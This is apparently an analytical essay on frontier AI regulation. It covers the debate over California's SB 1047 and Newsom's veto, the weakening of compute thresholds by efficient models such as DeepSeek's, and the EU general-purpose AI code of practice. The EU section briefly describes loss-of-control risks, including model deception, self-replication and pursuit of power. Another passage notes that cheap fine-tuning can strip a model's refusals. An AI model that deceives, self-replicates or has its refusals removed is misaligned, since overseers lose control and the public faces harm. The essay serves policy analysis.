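Ng reasonably replied that users can get around the safeguards of open and closed models alike. But if safeguards fail so easily, the most important precaution is deciding whether to release a model, and only the developer can make that decision. Criminal law punishes the attacker without requiring the developer to check anything first. Ng also objected in TIME that no company can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology. That is true, but by then the bill required only reasonable care.

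How much liability the bill added was disputed. Brookings argued that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, and that the bill largely clarified what this meant. When Wiener made a similar claim, Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. Such contracts protect a developer from claims by its customers, but the victims of an attack on a power grid usually have no contract with the developer.

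In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), Bengio compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food and wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", yet he also praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments. The bill's yearly audits would have partly addressed this inconsistency, but developers would still have designed the tests.

### Open models and university research

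In July, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, endorsed an argument by Ng, commenting that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. Li argued that developers who were liable for other people's misuse would become defensive, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could switch off. Universities, she argued, would then lose the open models that their students learn from. Ng added that outside researchers use open models to find flaws, so fewer open models would mean less safety.

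The journalist Garrison Lovely called Li's claim about the "kill switch" false in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. This is slightly unfair, because Li's article appeared in Fortune on 6 August, before legislators clarified that the shutdown duty excluded downloaded copies. Lovely also pointed out that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited the article mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune should have told its readers this, just as it told them that Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's reply.

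The argument about liability continued after the amendments. Wiener described the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a concession to open-source developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), but the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over modifications costing less than that. Bengio acknowledged that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this was justified because nobody can recall an open model after its release. People were already using one open model to produce child pornography on a massive scale, against the developer's terms. Wiener was right that the bill didn't ban open models, but a developer that found a serious danger in testing might have had to keep the weights private.

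Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The report supports caution, but its advice concerned the models available at the time, and SB 1047 covered none of those. Li conceded that academic models were also below the bill's threshold, but feared that more public investment would push them above it. A university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for one model to cross it.

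### Sacramento or Washington?

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill but supported its aim of developing frontier models safely. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, that federal agencies have the expertise, and that states would compete with those agencies for the few specialists available. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" (KQED, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*). Lofgren and Eshoo had previously defended California's privacy laws against Congress, but thought the state should defer to Congress on this issue.

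Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill was unconstitutional, because a state may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefits. It argued that the burden on the national market would be tremendous and that developers could escape the law by leaving California, but the burden would be smaller the more easily they could leave. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the prediction that companies would flee a "tired argument", since the rules would apply to any company doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz had found no condition about doing business in California in the July text.

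The bill's defenders mostly agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. Wiener wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Anthropic was concerned that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time". OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported, on the government's AI Safety Institute, researchers' access to AI resources, and education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a company to test a model. OpenAI also relied on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by December 2026.

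### What each side expected, and when

The dispute was about future models, but in the letters and articles discussed here, only Anthropic gave a range of years and no one gave a probability. On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun responded that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on inexperience and "wild overestimates" of how fast their employers could make progress. He gave no forecast of his own.

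| Who | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A potential for serious misuse, especially in hacking and biology | Perhaps in as little as one to three years |
| Bengio and colleagues | Some catastrophic risks, without appropriate precautions | Possibly "within years, rather than decades" |
| Wiener | Models able to help make biological weapons | Approaching rapidly; no date |
| LeCun | Slower progress than supporters thought | No date |
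| OpenAI | A transformation comparable to the telephone or the internet | Already beginning; no date for dangerous abilities |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Training compute growing 4.1-fold a year | Three times as many covered models within a year |

Anthropic's range ran from August 2025 to August 2027, and for hacking it proved about right.

Some opponents accepted that AI was advancing quickly. Andreessen Horowitz used this against the bill, arguing that its thresholds would soon cover start-ups, just as the 1990s export controls on supercomputers would now cover smartphones. But the bill also set a minimum cost of $100 million, so models would have fallen out of its scope as computing became cheaper. The comparison held only for fine-tuned models, which had no minimum cost until the August amendments.

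Among SB 1047's opponents, OpenAI came closest to sharing the supporters' expectations. It wrote of "rapid advancements" and wanted regulation of frontier models, and Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system far stricter than SB 1047. OpenAI's letter gave no dates for dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear whether the company agreed with Anthropic's range, but its objection to a state law would have been the same either way.

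### The evidence dilemma

Anthropic called the speed of progress the "key dilemma" of AI regulation. Fast progress makes a law urgent, because a legislature that waits for better evidence may have no rule when it needs one. But the methods for reducing risk are changing too, so any particular rule adopted early is likely to be wrong. It may require useless tests or set its threshold in the wrong place.

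One can write the choice as a rough calculation. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe before legislators could pass a better law, D the damage, r the share of that damage the early law would prevent, and C the cost of the law, including the research it discourages. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × r × D > C

LeCun mostly disputed how likely a catastrophe was. Lofgren and Meta doubted that a law could prevent much without good tests, and Li worried about the harm the law itself would do. These different objections partly explain why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments.

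Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10% and the law would prevent a fifth of the damage. For a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage, the law is worth up to $10 million. Several companies could easily spend that much on audits and lawyers. For a pandemic that costs a trillion dollars, the law is worth up to $20 billion. The answer depends mostly on how bad the worst case is, for which the evidence was weakest.

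Waiting for evidence is only useful if it arrives early enough to act on. SB 1047's penalties for harmful violations would have started in January 2026, almost two years after Wiener introduced the bill. Measured against August 2025, the earliest date in Anthropic's range, that would have been slightly late, although the bill's opponents considered it premature. On the other hand, legislators can't count on correcting a mistake quickly. More than two years after EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations, the Commission had not committed to updating it.

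Anthropic's solution was adaptable regulation, like the company-written protocols it had proposed in July. In its view, more prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft, might make sense in as little as two or three years. Anthropic also warned that illogical or burdensome rules could discredit the whole effort, and thought the bill's supporters had underestimated this problem until very late.

### What Newsom's veto message said

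Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' five claims. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He did not mention open-source AI, although Li, Ng, LeCun and Meta had all warned that the bill would harm it.

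Newsom's first reason for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of how fast models are improving and what dangers this brings.

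Newsom praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren had used the same words in her letter to Wiener seven weeks earlier, so Newsom's staff had probably read it. She commended the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*. Ng also celebrated it in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* as a step towards regulation based on "science, not science-fiction", although Newsom took the danger more seriously than Ng did.

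### Do the reasons support a veto?

Newsom was right that small models can also be dangerous, and an Assembly committee had made the same point in June. That justifies adding rules for dangerous small models, as Biden's executive order had done with a lower threshold for biological models, but it doesn't justify leaving large models without rules. Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would make the public complacent, and the same objection applies to any law that solves only part of a problem, including the AI bills he had just signed.

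Newsom also called the bill both too narrow and too strict. Both complaints can be right if a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a size threshold would then miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. This is the most charitable reading, and a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds. The remedy would be a better way of choosing which models to test, but Newsom did not propose one. Covering smaller models would also have extended the bill to the start-ups that its opponents wanted to protect.

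A rule based on sensitive uses instead of model size would have missed the harms that SB 1047 was written to prevent. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a pathogen isn't working in a high-risk environment or making a critical decision in Newsom's sense. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that such an approach lets companies develop models unsafely and then restricts what they tell users to do, with no way to enforce it. Newsom's remark about basic functions was also misleading. The bill's duties applied once, to the model and its developer, so a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties.

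Newsom's request for evidence is the strongest of his three reasons. Wiener had relied on a forecast and a few experts' opinions, and a careful study of the trend could have produced a better threshold. But SB 1047 would have produced some of this evidence, since developers had to test their models, keep detailed records and publish redacted audit reports. It also required the state to update the compute thresholds every year, an attempt to "keep pace with the technology", as Newsom wanted. No study of existing models could have shown for certain what the next ones would do, so his standard needed a limit on how long the state should wait.

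In September 2024, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models to produce the trajectory analysis, according to a later press release from California State Senator Wiener's office. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Fei-Fei Li.

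## 2024 to 2026: Cheaper training and reasoning models strain the compute threshold

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he worried that small models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones. Three months later, in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek made this worry more concrete by releasing DeepSeek-V3. The model did about as well on common benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-4o, but DeepSeek had trained it with far less compute than those who set the thresholds had assumed a leading model would need.

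V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the computing set as the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of SB 1047's. GPT-4, a weaker model, had taken roughly six times as much as V3. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, V3's computing would have cost about $2.3 million, which is also far below SB 1047's $100 million minimum. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download the weights of both models.

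### Hooker's critique and the replies

In July 2024, Sara Hooker warned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time she led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, and the lab turned her essay into a primer for policymakers. She mainly argued that the relationship between compute and capability was changing too fast for any fixed threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the best score of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

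These examples support Hooker's claim less than they seem to, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training the smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Meta had trained it on a great deal of text. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for the claim than the models Hooker could cite in 2024.

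Hooker also complained that none of the policies gave a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and the legal texts indeed give none. White House officials explained the American number only as a line above existing models, which supports her point that nobody had tied it to a particular danger. She thought nobody could, because some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute, while others have improved erratically.

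She also criticized the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming more dangerous than earlier ones. The lower threshold covered only models trained *primarily* on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

Heim and Koessler replied within weeks that Hooker's essay raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance and misdescribed the laws. They defended compute only as a first filter, whereas she had judged it as a measure of risk. They also expected algorithms to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, although small models sometimes beat larger ones.

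The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which never reach those tests because nobody has to examine them.

### How capability separates from training compute

Developers have several ways to get more capability from the same training compute, or to move computation to a stage that the threshold doesn't count.

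Better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported about 2.5 times the training efficiency of its previous generation. A gain of that size lets a developer match a training run of 10^26 operations with only 4 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

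In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Learning from the teacher's worked examples takes much less compute than learning the same skills from raw text. The teacher may have taken 10^26 operations to train, but that compute doesn't normally appear in the student's total.

In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. To make a reasoning model, the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, and the later stages have since become much more important.

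Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth more than V3 alone, and R1's additional training presumably explains most of the difference. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training now looks worse than the EU's decision to count all the stages.

**Computation at the time of use.** A model can also do better if it thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. This is called inference compute, and training thresholds ignore it. V3 needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes

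2 × (37 × 10^9) × 1,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10^13 operations

A thousand attempts at the same question take 7.4 × 10^16 floating-point operations. One Nvidia H100 could do that in about three minutes at the speed Meta achieved in training, though generating text is usually slower. A company with millions of users can't run that many attempts for every question, but someone attacking a single bank can.

Hooker pointed out that many products pass a request through several models, or give a model a search engine and other tools. The finished system can do things that none of its models can do alone. The thresholds apply to one model at a time, and in 2024 there was no guidance on whether to add up the training compute of all the models in such a system.

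### The legal loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined how a developer might use such techniques to stay below a threshold on purpose. For instance, a developer whose model is just under the line could improve it with heavy fine-tuning instead of training a larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for gaps of this kind in Biden's order and the EU AI Act and proposed a repair for each:

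| Technique | The gap | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Biden's order did not make clear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Neither law made clear whether reuse counts if the starting model is below the threshold | Assume that reuse saved up to ten times the compute |
| Expanding a trained model instead of starting again | Neither law covered cases where both the old and the new model are below the threshold | Assume that expansion saved 20–76% of the compute |
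| Spending more on each answer | Neither law counted inference compute | Take it into account when calculating whether a model passes |

The 15% figure comes from experiments in which fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the model's original compute. To account for reuse, the regulator multiplies the compute a developer spends by a factor that reflects the assumed saving. If a developer distils a student model with 2 × 10^24 operations and the regulator assumes a tenfold saving, the student counts as 2 × 10^25 operations and falls into the EU's upper tier. For expansion, a saving of 76% means multiplying by 1 / (1 − 0.76), or about 4.2.

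They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute on each answer usually makes up for a 100-fold cut in training compute. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much makes up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 for a user willing to pay for the extra inference.

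These repairs would make the threshold more complicated. A developer knows how many operations it has used, but not how many it would have needed without a shortcut. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure the savings. A developer that distils a competitor's closed model may not know how much compute the competitor used to train it. When training ends, nobody knows how much compute customers will use for each answer.

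Their advice on Biden's order also became obsolete within weeks, when Trump revoked the order. The European Commission has since written a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

Most of these efficiency gains are ordinary technical progress, as Heim and Koessler say, so "loophole" is a slightly misleading word for them. DeepSeek had good reason to use less compute even without a threshold, because American export controls limited the chips it could buy. But a regulator who relies on a compute threshold to decide which capable models to examine will still miss the efficient ones, whatever their developers intended.

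### Forecasts of how many models will pass

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute that developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes in line with past patterns. It forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% ranges). The number of models newly exceeding each threshold would rise every year.

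Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method. It projected the largest training run of each year, assuming growth of 4.6 times a year, and placed other models below it according to the historical distribution. It forecast ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in the cautious scenario and 80 in the aggressive one), and more than 200 by 2030. These figures cover only notable, publicly known models and count models built on the same pre-training run as one.

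CSIS cited an Epoch count of three models above 10^26 in May 2026, less than a third of what the forecasters had expected by then. Secrecy probably explains some of the shortfall. Epoch has no compute estimate for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its count is better treated as a minimum.

### Which models of 2025 and 2026 are above the lines

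In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. The 2026 count has only eighteen or so, probably because Epoch's list includes speculative cases. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For many others, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of about two. Its estimates for GPT-4.5 have been both above and below 10^26, and this list gives 6.4 × 10^25.

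The three clearest cases above 10^26 are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, and more doubtfully Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is still the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
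|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |

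Differences of a few points are within the margin of error, and the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored twenty points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, and roughly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth.

The EU's 10^25 threshold covered the leading closed models, as intended, but the best open-weight models of 2025 stayed below it. The American threshold worked less well. It was meant to cover GPT-4's successors, but if the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the most capable model of August 2025 was below it.

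DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below the EU's compute threshold, well within the Commission's 30% margin for error. Whether the model belongs in the upper tier could therefore depend on how DeepSeek counts its later training and synthetic data.

Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold of 10^25 training operations. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (华尔街见闻) reports that about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active on each token, and that Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Reaching 10^26 would take 160 trillion, which is much less likely. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 was then fourth in the world on a widely used index of model quality. K3 was also open, so anyone could download a model near the frontier that was probably still below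 the 10^26 threshold in American state law.

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

The simplest response to the growing number of models is to raise the threshold, but other triggers could replace or supplement it. On the estimates above, they would have had quite different effects in 2025:

| Trigger | What it would have covered in 2025 |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Grok 3, Grok 4 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 |
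| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Also GPT-5 and perhaps Claude Sonnet 4, but no leading open-weight model |
| A score of at least 145 on Epoch's index | GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but also GPT-5 mini |
| More than $100 million of computing for one model | Much the same models as 10^26 operations |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; probably not those from DeepSeek or Moonshot |
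| Large research spending by the developer | All the work of the biggest American laboratories, including unreleased models |

Raising the compute threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it would have made the EU's coverage worse in 2025. The Commission would have dropped GPT-5 and kept Grok 4, which scored slightly lower.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run needs no updating. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker prefers to rank each year's models on several measures and examine the top 5–10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with it.

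A relative threshold would make a company's duties depend on its competitors' training runs, which it may not know about. It would also release older models from scrutiny just because someone had trained a bigger one, even though a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one comes out.

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and they are the only trigger in the table that would have covered DeepSeek-V3.2. But general benchmarks measure danger only roughly. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, scored 146, and it isn't clear that a regulator should have spent time on it.

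The comparable-performance test that legislators cut from SB 1047 would probably have covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test would have applied to models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about as well as Grok 4, which used five times the compute of that 2024 standard and benefited from another year of improvements in methods.

Cost and revenue tests mainly protect small companies. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, training GPT-5 cost about $46 million and Grok 4 about $350 million. A cost test therefore measures compute in dollars, and a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test, like the one California added in SB 53, is easy to check but says little about what a company's models can do. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would be exempt until its revenue reached the threshold.

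Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed **regulating the developer**. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argued that the heaviest duties should depend on the company, with a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. A regulator would then examine how the company protects its research, uses models internally and manages risk, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank rather than each loan.

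This deals well with most of the techniques described above. A company can't escape the rules by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or by splitting a system into several models. The rules also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. An efficient newcomer could still fall outside the rules, as DeepSeek might have, given V3's low training cost. But DeepSeek also spent money on staff, failed experiments and its own chips, so the cost of one training run isn't enough to tell whether the rules would have covered it.

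### The remaining case for a compute filter

The main practical argument for compute thresholds is still that developers can apply them before training starts, unlike capability tests. Despite their criticism, Epoch and the Google DeepMind writers still describe pre-training compute as a primary driver of capabilities. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures, such as capability tests to find the most capable models and user numbers to find the most widely used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that courts and regulators might treat training compute as evidence of risk even where no law sets a threshold.

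The other argument for a compute threshold is about timing. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model with a very large training run, the threshold brings that model to a regulator's attention before models trained with less compute have the same ability. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's capability score with about a seventh of the compute, but it did so eight months later.

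Eight months is enough time to test a model and warn hospitals or banks, but all of the frontier laws took longer than that to pass. The gap may also be shrinking for the abilities that worry legislators most. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a shrinking gap between open and closed models in hacking, and that it singled out two open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

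## 2025 to 2026: The EU rules for general-purpose models take effect

The EU AI Act sets out the duties for the most capable tier of models in less than a page. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be or how much risk is too much. The Act left these details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The code was due in May 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

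### How the code changed in drafting

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Several of the experts had already argued for regulating frontier models. Yoshua Bengio had defended SB 1047, Markus Anderljung was the first author of "Frontier AI Regulation", and Daniel Privitera had called in 2023 for strict rules for only the strongest models.

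Three drafts of the code came out, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025)). The first listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of models to automate AI research. Meta complained in February 2025 that the code's requirements were unworkable, and the Trump administration lobbied against the code that spring.

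The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list of risks that developers must consider to four and let them decide whether to consider discrimination. Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law Parliament had passed. The final code keeps the four mandatory risks but also requires developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Automated AI research is no longer listed as a separate risk, but the code's definition of loss of control covers it.

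### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. A developer that follows this chapter goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
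2. It identifies the risks its model might pose. The four compulsory ones are always included.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator.
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it set in advance, leaving a safety margin.
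5. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protects the weights from theft. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.
6. It sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead, normally by the day of release.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

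The acceptance criteria are mainly tiers of capability. For hacking, a developer might set one tier at the ability to break into a small firm's badly protected network and the next at the ability to break into a well-defended bank without human help. The developer must decide beforehand which safeguards each tier would need. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended a similar approach in 2024.

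Each developer sets its own tiers, so a company in a hurry could set them too high. But it has to justify them to the AI Office, which can compare them with competitors' tiers.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, the pursuit of power, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The Act mentions similar dangers only in a recital, but the code requires every signatory with a model in the upper tier to assess them.

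It also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest capability tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. Neither the Act nor SB 1047 had required any company to provide its AI timelines.

### Signatures and refusals

About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that the company would sign but said he worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

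Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

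Kaplan had a point about scope, since the Act doesn't mention capability tiers or forecasts. But a company that refuses to sign is still subject to the Act and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Meta gained some freedom in how to meet its duties, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

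### The Commission's guidelines

The code explains what developers must do but not which models count. The Commission answered that in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, a date given in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025). A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act's recital had suggested a billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after

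10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or about 17 trillion, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The figure is only an indication. A model that can do nothing but play chess isn't general-purpose however much compute it took.

Training runs of this size are cheap enough that the Act can cover university laboratories and small companies. These developers have only the lighter duties of Article 53, because the strictest duties start at 10^25 floating-point operations.

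For either threshold, a developer counts all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including reinforcement learning, but not runs that only test the model. By defining the count this way, the Commission closed one of the gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos had found.

The guidelines also make somebody who modifies a model responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $9 million at the low price that Heim and Koessler assume. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 1.1 × 10^24, or less than $800,000. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model in the upper tier.

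A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. If the model is in the upper tier, the company takes on the full duties for systemic risk. The threshold exempts nearly all businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, but it also exempts a start-up that spends $50,000 on removing a model's refusals, which can make the model far more dangerous. As under SB 1047, though, the original developer has to consider how people might modify its model when it assesses the risks.

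### Requests for a pause, and the digital omnibus

A month before the duties began, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code later that month.

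In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the digital omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the proposal as postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. It did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The version that the EU adopted in 2026 has fixed dates, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out:

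| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
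| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

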